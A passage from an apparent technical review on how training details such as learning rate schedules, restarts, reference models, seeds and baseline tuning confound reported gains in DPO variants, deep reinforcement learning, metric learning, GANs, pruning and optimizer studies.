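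In a stronger test, Gorbatovski and colleagues varied β for both methods on the dialogue task. The models scored similarly while they stayed close to the SFT model, but further away, TR-DPO scored higher at the same KL divergence. They conclude that lowering β cannot achieve the same effect. This is the best evidence that updating the reference has an effect a β search would miss. However, they tested one 2.8-billion-parameter model, used GPT-4 to score answers to 150 provocative prompts, and had chosen α and τ on the same dataset.

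### Stepwise DPO with a random split

Kim and colleagues trained SOLAR, a model with 10.7 billion parameters, first on about 12,000 pairs from a dataset called OpenOrca and then on about 60,000 from UltraFeedback. They put OpenOrca first because the SFT model already ranked more of its pairs correctly. The score is an average over four tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness:

| | Average | TruthfulQA |
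|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.51 | 58.80 |
| DPO on all pairs at once | 72.67 | 67.90 |
| Stepwise DPO, easy pairs first | 74.31 | 72.45 |
| Stepwise DPO, random split | 72.56 | 67.81 |

With a random split, stepwise DPO still had its restart and updated reference, but it scored slightly below ordinary DPO. Together, the two changes gave no measurable gain in this experiment, though one could have helped while the other hurt. The 1.6-point gain depended on the order of the data, and about 70% of it came from TruthfulQA. Running ordinary DPO on data in the same order, with one schedule and a frozen reference, would show whether the rounds are necessary.

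Their preliminary experiments better isolate the effect of the reference model. They trained two Mistral-based models on UltraFeedback and changed only the reference. Compared with the usual SFT reference, a Mistral model that Intel had already trained with DPO raised the average by 1.3 points for both models. The much larger SOLAR-0-70B lowered it by 1.0 for one model and raised it by 0.5 for the other. These runs involved no restart, so the reference itself can affect the result, but Intel's model also introduced the effects of the data Intel trained it on.

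### SPIN and longer training

SPIN started from the SFT version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 whose developers used DPO for its final stage. Chen and colleagues changed the amount of data, the learning rate and β as the rounds went on. Each round lasted two epochs with batches of 64, and from the second round on they added the previous round's pairs to the new ones:

| Round | Pairs | Updates | Peak learning rate | β | Score | Gain |
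|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 1,560 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.1 | 60.80 | 2.66 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 3,130 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.1 | 62.12 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 3,130 | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.1 | 62.97 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 3,130 | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | 5.0 | 63.16 | 0.19 |

The score is an average over six tests. The SFT model scored 58.14 and the DPO-trained Zephyr scored 61.31. One more epoch of SFT lowered the SFT model's score to 57.23, which rules out further imitation of the same dataset as an explanation for SPIN's gain. But this result is weak evidence about schedules, because SFT uses a different loss and no rejected answers.

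Chen and colleagues also continued the first round for more epochs on the same 50,000 pairs. Most of the improvement came in the first two epochs, and longer training never reached the second round's score. But the second round introduced new answers, twice as many pairs, an updated reference model and a restart all at once, so the comparison can't show which of these changes helped.

Chen and colleagues take the shrinking gains as a sign that the model was approaching its limit, but changes to the training settings could also explain them. The peak learning rate fell by a factor of five before the third round, and β rose by a factor of fifty before the fourth. Both changes would keep the model closer to the one from the previous round, which could shrink the gains even if there was more to learn.

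### Iterative DPO with fresh answers

Liu and colleagues report the largest gains from repeated rounds. They trained OpenChat, another model based on Mistral 7B, for one epoch per round with a cosine schedule and a peak learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, choosing β from three values each round.

| | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat | 17.7% | 12.4% | 13.0% |
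| DPO, one round | 29.6% | 30.4% | 22.1% |
| Three rounds | 45.5% | 57.6% | 18.1% |
| Three rounds with length penalty | 50.5% | 50.3% | 20.7% |

Training on the first round's pairs for more than one epoch brought no significant gain. Two more rounds added 16 points without the length penalty and 21 with it. The first round used answers from an existing dataset that GPT-4 had ranked, while the later rounds used the model's own answers, judged by a reward model. Fresh answers could plausibly explain a gain this large, but the experiment does not separate their effect from the effects of the restarts and the updated reference.

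The gain also depends on the benchmark. On Arena-Hard, both three-round models scored below the one-round model. Without the penalty, answers grew to nearly three times the length of GPT-4's. The length correction on AlpacaEval 2 removes only part of the advantage that longer answers get, so some of the 16 points may come from the judge's bias toward them.

Two other experiments hold more of the training constant. One, in *AIPO* (2024), divides the same total number of pairs into more or fewer rounds. More rounds with fewer pairs each gave better and more stable results, up to a point, so extra data does not explain the gain. However, the numbers of restarts, reference updates and sets of fresh answers all rose together. With the chosen setting of 20,000 pairs per round in batches of 256, training restarts after only about 78 updates.

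*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) compares fixed and updated references in training that already uses rounds and fresh answers. The updated reference performed much better. The paper attributes this to the fixed reference penalizing the total distance from the first model, while an updated one removes that overall limit. Strengthening the penalty fivefold also reduced the improvement in each round. Both results suggest that the model benefited from moving further from the first model, which a weaker penalty on a fixed reference might also allow. However, *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that if noisy labels damage the model in one round, the damaged model becomes the next round's reference, and the errors can build up.

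Researchers can limit this accumulation by returning to the first model at the start of every round. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) includes this version of iterative DPO in a study of whether repeated training exaggerates a model's personality traits. The two traits tested did not grow stronger from round to round. The study did not measure answer quality, but the same design would let researchers generate new answers each round without carrying earlier rounds' updates into the final model.

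### Repeated data and restarts in other training

Extra epochs can help in other kinds of training. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) fixed the total number of training tokens and repeated a specialized subset between one and seven times, filling the rest with web text that appeared once. Mathematical text worked best with about five repetitions, and code, Wikipedia and medical text with fewer. Their theoretical model treats each pass as a trade-off between learning more of the useful content and fitting more of the noise, and in it more noise never increases the best number of passes. Preference labels are often noisy, which would fit the weak results from extra DPO epochs, but nobody has shown that the pretraining result applies to DPO.

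Restarts also have some theoretical support. Elhishi, Roux and d'Aspremont (2026) proved in *Restart and Adaptive Acceleration in Stochastic Gradient Methods* that restarts can speed up training when the gradient stays large enough relative to the remaining loss. In the most favourable case, the gap to the lowest possible loss, measured on a smoothed version of the objective, shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of updates. The guarantee still holds approximately when the restart schedule is somewhat wrong.

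This theory gives little reason to expect a benefit from restarting DPO. It describes how quickly training lowers a fixed loss, and DPO loss predicts answer quality poorly. The best restart schedules in the theory also amount to lowering the learning rate in steps, and Elhishi and colleagues obtain the same convergence rates without restarts by choosing the step sizes directly. Liu and colleagues' iterative DPO instead returns to the same peak learning rate in every round. SPIN came closer to the theory by cutting its peak learning rate for the last two rounds.

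## What did audits of deep reinforcement learning find?

Several years before DPO appeared, researchers in deep reinforcement learning began checking where their field's gains came from. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards and learns to collect more of them. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network called the policy chooses the agent's actions. The closest precedent for the DPO question is a 2020 experiment that ran two algorithms with and without the same implementation details. Those details accounted for most of the newer algorithm's gain.

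Many of these studies used simulated robots that learn to move, such as the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and the Humanoid. The score, called the return, is the total reward a robot collects in one attempt.

### Same algorithm, different results

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, tested four popular algorithms, changing one setting at a time and doing five runs for each. Changing only the network size could make an algorithm succeed or fail. On Hopper, PPO (one of the four) averaged a return of 2,790 with two layers of 64 units and 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units. Updates to the larger network changed the policy about 33 times as much, measured by KL divergence, so the larger network may just have needed a lower learning rate.

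They also ran TRPO, PPO's predecessor, in three public codebases:

| TRPO code | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,674 | 1,939 |
| rllab | 1,303 | 834 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 | 205 |

A new method that scored 1,500 on HalfCheetah would beat TRPO in two of these codebases and lose to it in the third. The codebases differed in details that papers rarely mentioned. For example, rllab predicted future rewards with a linear function, while the others used a neural network.

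In the best-known experiment, Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times with identical settings but different random seeds, then split the runs at random into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that a reader who saw them under different names would have concluded that one algorithm was better. A t-test gave p = 0.0016, which is probably too low, because the test used the whole course of training and neighbouring points on a learning curve are not independent.

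Most of the papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed averaged their results over five runs or fewer. Two papers reported only their top two, three or five runs, which inflates scores just as picking the best of many settings does.

### Crossing the algorithm with its additions

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) examined why Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) did better than Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). TRPO makes successful actions more likely but limits the KL divergence between the policies before and after each update. PPO replaces that limit with a clipped loss, which gives no further benefit for changing an action's probability by more than a set percentage, typically 20%.

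OpenAI's standard PPO code also contained nine additions that the TRPO baseline lacked:

- learning rate annealing, a gradual decay used on some tasks
- clipping of long gradients
- scaling of rewards
- clipping of rewards
- normalization of the agent's observations
- clipping of observations
- a special initialization of the network's weights
- tanh activation functions
- clipping of changes in the value network, which predicts future rewards

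Engstrom and colleagues first tested four of these in PPO: learning rate annealing, reward scaling, initialization and value clipping. They trained agents with all 16 combinations on two tasks, searched the learning rate separately for each combination, and used five seeds. Annealing, reward scaling and initialization each had a significant effect, and PPO needed them to reach its highest rewards. Because of the separate searches, a badly chosen constant rate does not explain the benefit of annealing.

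They then ran each algorithm with and without the additions, training at least 80 agents for every average:

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

The usual comparison is between the first row and the last. On Walker2d it gives PPO a gain of 501. The middle rows make it possible to split that gain, in either of two orders:

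| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain | +501 | +470 | +220 |
| Change the algorithm first | −56 | +99 | +88 |
| Then add the additions | +557 | +371 | +132 |
| Add the additions first | +259 | +423 | +444 |
| Then change the algorithm | +242 | +47 | −224 |

On Walker2d, PPO's loss lowers the return slightly without the additions and raises it by 242 with them. One way to divide the credit is to average each change's effect over the two orders in which the changes can be made, as the Shapley value does. The additions then account for 81% of the gain on Walker2d and 84% on Hopper. On Humanoid they account for 131%, because PPO's loss lowers the return on average.

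Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the choice between PPO and TRPO has no significant effect once both use the same code-level additions. Their confidence intervals don't fully support this, because the algorithms differ on two tasks, though neither is consistently better. With the additions, PPO's 95% interval on Walker2d (3,157 to 3,426) lies entirely above TRPO's (2,976 to 3,126), and on Humanoid it lies entirely below.

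The comparison was also not perfectly even. PPO used the additions as they stood in OpenAI's code, whereas TRPO's came from a search over combinations, which may have produced part of its lead on Humanoid. TRPO also used a schedule for its KL limit instead of learning rate annealing. Because the additions were made together, the four-way comparison does not show how much the learning rate schedule contributed by itself.

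Many researchers credited PPO's success to the clipping in its loss. Another experiment removed the clipping and searched over the additions. This version matched standard PPO on Hopper and Humanoid and did worse only on Walker2d.

The formula helps to explain why clipping mattered so little. At the start of each round of updates, the new and old policies are identical, so every probability ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect on the first step. The size of that step depends on the learning rate and the gradient. In training, the largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit that clipping was supposed to enforce. The effect of the objective depended on the optimizer, as it did with the built-in decay of DPO's loss.

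### Sampling many choices at once

Testing every combination of choices soon becomes impossible, because fifty yes-or-no choices have about $10^{15}$ combinations. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, built more than 50 choices into one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five robot tasks. When they set every choice at random, almost no agents learned. They therefore sorted the choices into eight groups, randomly varied the choices in one group at a time, and kept the rest at settings close to PPO's defaults. They included the learning rate in every group because it was likely to interact with the other choices.

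The study compared two values of a choice, such as two loss functions, by the 95th percentile of the scores for each. The best of $k$ random draws falls on average at the $k/(k+1)$ quantile, so the 95th percentile is roughly the best score a team would get from 20 random tries. This gave every value about the same tuning budget.

The loss function did matter in this study. PPO's loss was the best of six on four tasks and close to the best on the fifth, though it may have had some advantage because the settings outside each group came from PPO's defaults. The two weakest losses were the only ones with no mechanism for keeping the policy close to the one that collected the data. This fits the results on PPO and TRPO, which both have such a mechanism. Gorbatovski and colleagues found a similar pattern in preference optimization, where pairwise losses differed more from pointwise ones than from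 each other.

Andrychowicz and colleagues found that some of the largest effects came from details that papers rarely reported. Starting with smaller weights in the policy's last layer raised the score on Humanoid by 66%. The learning rate mattered a great deal, but decaying it to zero brought only small gains, except on the four-legged Ant, where the gain was 15%. Engstrom and colleagues had found that decay mattered more, possibly because they measured the final return. Andrychowicz and colleagues averaged returns over all of training, which dilutes any benefit that appears only at the end.

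### Reversed conclusions on Atari games

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied how far chance could explain published rankings. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games with two to three hours of play per game. Most papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs and reported the median score across games. They drew small sets of runs from their 100 to see what papers with so few runs might have reported.

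The median scores varied so much that reliable comparisons needed 50 to 100 runs. In a test that artificially raised one algorithm's scores, detecting a 25% improvement took 25 runs and detecting a 10% improvement took 100.

Some published rankings did not hold up. The algorithm DER was probably better than OTR, although OTR had the higher published score. DER also appeared worse than CURL, but CURL was evaluated with something similar to the highest score reached during training, while most earlier work used scores from the end of training. Under CURL's protocol, DER scored far above CURL's published result. The equivalent in preference optimization would be to compare one method's best checkpoint on AlpacaEval 2 with another method's final checkpoint.

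Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting interval estimates instead of single numbers. They use a stratified bootstrap, which draws runs with replacement separately for each game, recomputes the overall score, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these scores. For the overall score they prefer the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of all the runs and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and less noisy than the median.

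They also calculated the probability that a run of a new algorithm beats a run of an older one on the same task, and averaged it over all tasks. Two equally good algorithms would score 50%. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, several claimed improvements scored between 50 and 70%, and one scored between 40 and 50%. A small but real advantage could produce a score of 60%, so that score doesn't mean the new algorithm has a 40% chance of being worse.

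### Did reporting improve?

Some of the recommendations caught on. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) describe the bootstrap interval for the interquartile mean as one of the field's most popular measures of uncertainty, but object that many papers still don't report how much individual runs differ. With enough runs, the interval around an average becomes narrow even if a large share of the runs fail. In one of their tasks, about 30% of 100 PPO runs failed, and the range of one standard deviation around the mean did not include the failures.

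Getting researchers to do more runs has been harder. In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) write that the more rigorous methods take so much compute that few researchers have adopted them. Of the 144 empirical reinforcement learning papers they surveyed from the 2022 NeurIPS conference, 131 compared algorithms on benchmarks. Only 73 included ablations, and 51 had experiments on how the algorithm works. Jordan and colleagues recommend more experiments of this last kind because they can answer useful questions with less compute.

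Jordan and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals could need around 100 seeds per task to be reliable, while Agarwal and colleagues considered ten runs enough on Atari 100k. The numbers differ partly because Jordan and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring the intervals for all eight of their algorithms to be correct at the same time. Meeting that standard depends on rare outcomes that a few runs seldom include.

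*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, shows that three seeds can be misleading. On two of its eight tasks, the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results. Some teams now use many more seeds. For example, *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) compares variants over 50 shared seeds and analyses the differences seed by seed.

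Differences between codebases have also persisted. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested five PPO implementations on 56 Atari games with matching settings. Three beat a human tester's score in half of their runs, and the other two did so in less than 15%. The three better implementations still differed significantly on nine games. Giving them the same limit on game length removed the difference on three of those nine.

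Hundal and colleagues also repeated three experiments from an earlier study, using a different implementation of the same algorithm. In two of them, the setting that had clearly won before was now level with at least one alternative. They report these outcomes as flipped, but with five runs per setting, the new experiments could have missed a real advantage, so these are failures to confirm the original result more than reversals. Hundal and colleagues also identified 23 papers, published between 2017 and 2024, that treated implementations as interchangeable.

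### How well does the comparison with DPO hold?

Offline preference optimization avoids some of the randomness in these experiments. A reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, so a chance early action can change the data it learns from afterwards. DPO trains on a fixed dataset, and every run starts from the same pretrained model instead of random weights.

Tanaka and Mahmood measured the spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles of runs as a share of the possible range of scores. In their supervised learning experiments, which also used fixed datasets, this spread never exceeded 5%. If SimPO's scores follow a normal distribution, its standard deviation of 1.4 points across seeds implies a spread of about 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. By this measure, preference optimization looks more like supervised learning than deep reinforcement learning.

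Starting from a pretrained model does not by itself make results stable. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds in reinforcement learning on language models, where the model generates its own training data. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99 runs per method.

DPO results vary less between runs than deep reinforcement learning results, but the gains are also smaller, so differences between methods are still hard to detect. The intervals Engstrom and colleagues report imply that PPO's total gain on Walker2d was about one standard deviation between runs. Detecting a gain of that size with 80% power takes around 16 runs per method. SimPO's lead over DPO in the eight-loss comparison was 0.8 points, or 0.6 standard deviations if the spread was again 1.4 points. Detecting that lead with the same power would take about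 48 runs per method.

Preference optimization also has a source of error that the robot tasks lack. Its win rates depend on a judge model and its biases, whereas the simulator calculates a robot's return by a fixed rule. DPO runs are much shorter too. One epoch on UltraFeedback takes about 480 policy updates, while two million simulator steps take over 300,000 with the PPO settings that Henderson and colleagues list. Warm-up and Adam's averaging over many past gradients affect a larger share of a short run, so the details of the schedule may matter more.

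The 80% share for PPO's additions does not apply to DPO, because most of those additions, such as scaled rewards and normalized observations, have no counterpart there. The four-way design can still be used, with the new objective replacing PPO's loss and the new schedule replacing its additions. Engstrom and colleagues could train 80 agents per average because their networks had only two layers of 64 units. With a standard deviation of 1.4 points, detecting a 2-point average effect of the objective takes about four seeds in each of the four cells, or 16 runs after tuning. Detecting a 2-point difference in that effect between the old and new schedules takes about 16 seeds per cell, or 64 runs.

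## What did audits of computer vision and language model training find?

Researchers in computer vision and language model pretraining have also rerun published comparisons under stricter conditions. Large reported gains usually shrank once the older method had comparable tuning or a suitable learning rate schedule, but some improvements in each field were real. In two cases, a later study with better settings reversed part of an audit's negative conclusion.

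### Metric learning with tuned baselines

Metric learning trains a network to turn images into vectors, so that images of the same class, such as a bird species, end up close together. Its losses resemble those of preference optimization. The triplet loss takes an image, a second image of the same class at distance $d_p$ and a third of another class at distance $d_n$:

$$L = \max(0,\; d_p - d_n + m)$$

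Here $m$ is a target margin. The contrastive loss, which is equally old, sets separate distance limits for same-class and different-class pairs. Many papers on newer losses reported accuracy more than twice that of the contrastive loss.

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, traced these gains to several flaws. Some new methods used a stronger network than their baselines. Many papers copied baseline scores that seem to come from a 2016 implementation. That implementation used only a small part of each batch and set the triplet margin to 1, although the best value is around 0.1. Most papers also had no validation set and reported the highest test accuracy measured during training.

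Musgrave and colleagues retrained 13 losses on the same network. Each loss had 50 rounds of automated hyperparameter search, scored by cross-validation on the training classes, and then ten runs at its best setting. The table gives the share of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class, for five of the losses:

| Loss | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (2006) | 68.1% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
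| Triplet (2006) | 64.2% | 79.1% | 72.7% |
| CosFace (2018) | 67.3% | 85.5% | 75.8% |
| ArcFace (2019) | 67.5% | 85.4% | 76.2% |
| FastAP (2019) | 63.2% | 78.5% | 72.6% |

On birds, no newer loss beat the contrastive loss. ArcFace beat it by 3.7 points on cars and 3.1 points on products. The 95% intervals on both losses' scores for these two datasets are less than half a point either way, so the gains are real, but they are far short of a doubling. CosFace and ArcFace came from face recognition, and metric learning papers had left them out of their comparisons.

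The audit changed the baselines' code, the network, the tuning and the validation set together, so it doesn't show how much each flaw contributed. It also used the same network learning rate and a batch size of 32 for every loss. This batch size put FastAP at a disadvantage, since with batches of 256 it caught up with most of the other losses on bird images.

### GANs at equal search budgets

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. By 2017, researchers had proposed many losses for training GANs. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) tested seven kinds of GAN in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, the audit to which Li compared the 20-variant test. They used one architecture wherever possible and trained each method with 100 random hyperparameter settings on each of four datasets. They then reran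 each method's best setting with 50 seeds.

Their main measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It passes real and generated images through a pretrained classifier, summarizes each set of features by its mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and computes

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated. Lower is better. These are the averages for four of the methods:

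| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating GAN (the original) | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN with gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

Lucic and colleagues also resampled the 100 runs to estimate the best FID a team would reach with any smaller number of tries. With few tries, the methods were hard to tell apart, and a worse method with many tries could beat a better one with few. They concluded that no method consistently outperformed the original.

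That conclusion is stronger than their own averages support. WGAN had a lower FID than the original on all four datasets, and on three of them the gap was at least seven times its standard error across seeds. The 50 seeds do not measure how much luck affected the search over 100 settings, but they make it unlikely that the two methods were equal at the settings chosen. However, when Lucic and colleagues narrowed the search to ranges that had worked on Fashion-MNIST, those ranges also suited the original on other datasets, while WGAN was more sensitive to the change.

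Differences between architectures also persisted under shared evaluation. *StudioGAN* (2022) found that StyleGAN2 tends to produce more varied but lower-quality images than BigGAN.

### Pruning and the retraining schedule

Pruning offers the closest parallel to a schedule confound in preference optimization. It removes weights from a trained network to make it smaller, and a second round of training then recovers the lost accuracy. In the usual approach, fine-tuning, this retraining continues at the low learning rate with which the original training ended. Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020), in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, compared it with two alternatives:

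| Retraining for $t$ epochs | Starting weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Final values | Constant, at the last rate used |
| Weight rewinding | Values from $t$ epochs before the end | Repeats the last $t$ epochs of the schedule |
| Learning rate rewinding | Final values | Repeats the last $t$ epochs of the schedule |

For example, their 182-epoch schedule for the image classifier ResNet-56 started at a learning rate of 0.1 and dropped to 0.01 at epoch 91 and 0.001 at epoch 136. Fine-tuning for 91 epochs would keep the rate at 0.001. Learning rate rewinding would use 0.01 for 45 epochs and then 0.001 for 46, so it amounts to a restart.

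Both forms of rewinding beat fine-tuning at almost every retraining length. Learning rate rewinding, combined with the simple rule of removing the smallest weights, compressed the larger ResNet-50 by a factor of 5.96 without losing accuracy. A more complex method, which used reinforcement learning to decide how much of each layer to remove, had reached 5.13. Longer training may explain some of that difference, because the simple method retrained for 720 epochs (eight rounds of 90) and the complex one for 376. The comparisons at equal retraining lengths are therefore better evidence that the schedule itself helped.

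Renda and colleagues did not investigate why the schedule helped. Le and Hua (2021), in *Network Pruning That Matters*, found that it helped because of its high learning rate. Two other schedules that returned to a high rate did about as well as rewinding, so repeating the original schedule was unnecessary.

Le and Hua also separated the effect of restarting the learning rate from the effect of extra training. They took networks pruned gradually during training and trained them for 200 more epochs. Across seven combinations of network, dataset and amount of pruning, the extra epochs raised accuracy by an average of 0.2 points with a low constant learning rate and 1.1 points with a restart. Studies of repeated rounds of preference optimization lack this control.

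They then asked whether the schedule could make up for a bad choice of what to remove. They deleted filters (groups of weights that detect a pattern) at random, retrained with a restart and compared the results with published scores of more careful methods. Random deletion won seven of nine comparisons, three of them by less than 0.1 points. This comparison changes both the pruning method and the schedule, but for ResNet-34 on the ImageNet dataset, another experiment in the paper supplies the missing combination:

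| ResNet-34 | 2% of parameters removed | 11% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest filters removed, fine-tuning | 72.96% | 72.50% |
| Smallest filters removed, restart | 73.44% | 73.14% |
| Random filters removed, restart | 73.47% | 73.05% |

The restart added about half a point, and choosing the filters by size changed accuracy by less than 0.1. However, so few parameters were removed that the choice could have had little effect. Le writes in a summary of the study that random pruning did worse than removing the smallest filters when both had identical retraining. The random networks also kept the number of filters per layer that the careful methods had chosen, so they retained some of the benefit of those methods.

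Simple pruning with a restart also beat GAL, a method based on adversarial training, by 3.3 to 3.9 accuracy points on ResNet-50. Le and Hua matched GAL's retraining settings and the number of parameters removed. They did not report how much computation the simply pruned networks needed, so GAL's networks may still have been faster.

The schedule also changed the conclusion of an earlier audit. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018) had found that small networks trained from scratch often did as well as pruned ones, so starting from a large network seemed unnecessary. On the two ResNet-34 versions above, training from scratch with the same compute reached 73.03% and 72.91%, which was better than fine-tuning but 0.4 and 0.2 points worse than pruning with a restart. The 2018 study therefore probably underestimated pruning on ImageNet, although Le and Hua copied its scores for training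 from scratch and nobody tried a better schedule for those runs. On two smaller datasets, the approaches were about equal.

Some later pruning papers vary the learning rate used for retraining. *Trainability Preserving Neural Pruning* (2022) compares methods at both a high and a low rate. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Retraining* reports that a simple linear decay of the rate can make retraining much shorter.

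### An old network with a new recipe

Papers on new image classifiers often use ResNet-50, a design from 2015, as their baseline. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) kept its architecture but changed the optimizer, loss, learning rate schedule, regularization and image augmentation. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 75.3% in the original work to 80.4% after 600 epochs. Longer training explains only part of the gain, because a 100-epoch recipe reached 78.1% and the original used 90.

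They then compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a newer transformer of about the same size. For each network they developed a 300-epoch recipe, then trained both networks with both recipes:

| | ResNet-50's recipe | DeiT-S's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

Either ResNet-50 or DeiT-S can look better, depending on whose training recipe both use. When each uses its own recipe, which is the fairer comparison, DeiT-S leads by 0.5 points. DeiT-S originally scored 79.8%, 3.7 points above the 76.1% of a widely used ResNet-50, so updating the baseline removed most of the newer network's lead. ResNet-50's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points over 100 seeds, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the remaining lead. On a second test set, DeiT-S led under both recipes, though by only 0.2 points with ResNet-50's.

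Wightman and colleagues also tested the loss separately. They tried the standard cross-entropy loss and their replacement, binary cross-entropy, at several learning rates and strengths of weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. The best result was 79.3% with cross-entropy and 79.9% with binary cross-entropy, a gain of 0.6 points. Raising the learning rate from $2 \times 10^{-3}$ to $5 \times 10^{-3}$ with binary cross-entropy added 1.6 points, nearly three times as much. They ran each setting with one seed.

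### Language models and the half-decayed baseline

Some methods are meant to pretrain language models faster by skipping parts of the network or choosing more useful training examples. A common way of measuring the speedup puts the baseline at a disadvantage. If both methods run for 100,000 updates with cosine decay, and the new method finishes in 70% of the baseline's time, the baseline's learning rate is still 21% of its peak at that point. Models usually reach their best performance only after the learning rate has fully decayed, so the baseline looks worse than it would with a shorter schedule.

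Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, found this flaw in the original papers of four of the six methods they tested. They gave every method the same 6, 12 or 24 hours, converted to time on a reference machine, and made the learning rate decay fully by the end of each budget. For the language model T5, these were the scores on a test of following instructions:

| | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
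|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34.2 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| Layer stacking | 38.9 | 39.2 | 38.9 |
| Layer dropping | 31.5 | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| Lion | 20.8 | 30.7 | 33.7 |
| Sophia | 26.7 | 31.5 | 34.1 |

Layer stacking trains a shallow network first, then doubles its depth by copying the layers. It helped in short runs, passing the baseline's 12-hour score within 6 hours, but the lead was gone by 24 hours. On BERT, another language model, stacking scored 79.4 on a set of language tasks after 24 hours, compared with 78.3 for the baseline. Kaddour and colleagues do not count this as an improvement, but with three seeds and a baseline standard deviation of 1.1, they could have missed a real improvement.

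The two methods for choosing training examples, tested only on BERT, did not clearly improve its results even when Kaddour and colleagues ignored the time spent choosing, so that overhead does not explain the failure. Comparing against a baseline with a fully decayed learning rate changed the conclusion about speed, but the optimizers Lion and Sophia may have performed poorly for another reason. Kaddour and colleagues tuned both but adapted them to a T5 recipe built around AdamW. In a later audit with a broader search, Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW.

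### Optimizer speedups against a tuned AdamW

That audit was *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025). Papers on new optimizers had typically claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW in language model pretraining. Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. At the smaller sizes, they tuned each optimizer's hyperparameters, including the learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size, one at a time, and repeated this until no change brought a significant gain. The best values of most hyperparameters stayed stable across model sizes. For the others, they fitted formulas to the results from the smaller models and used them to set the values at 1.2 billion parameters.

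They measured speedup in training data. For each model size they fitted AdamW's final loss as a function of the number of training tokens $D$:

$$\hat{L}(D) = \alpha D^{-B} + c$$

where α, $B$ and $c$ are fitted constants. If a new optimizer reaches some loss with $D_{\text{new}}$ tokens and the curve implies that AdamW would need $D_{\text{AdamW}}$, the speedup is $D_{\text{AdamW}}/D_{\text{new}}$.

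Many of the papers used the same AdamW recipe, taken from GPT-3. Raising its learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, which equals the whole speedup that several papers claimed. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a tuned AdamW. The paper on the optimizer Soap tuned its baseline separately, and its claimed speedup of 1.4 times was the closest to the measured result.

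Using the same settings for every optimizer did not make comparisons fair. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so a common value would have hurt at least one of them. Rankings also changed as the learning rate decayed, so an optimizer that led mid-run could finish behind another. Sophia's developers had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which lowered AdamW's best learning rate. With proper shuffling, Sophia offered no significant speedup on models below 0.5 billion parameters.

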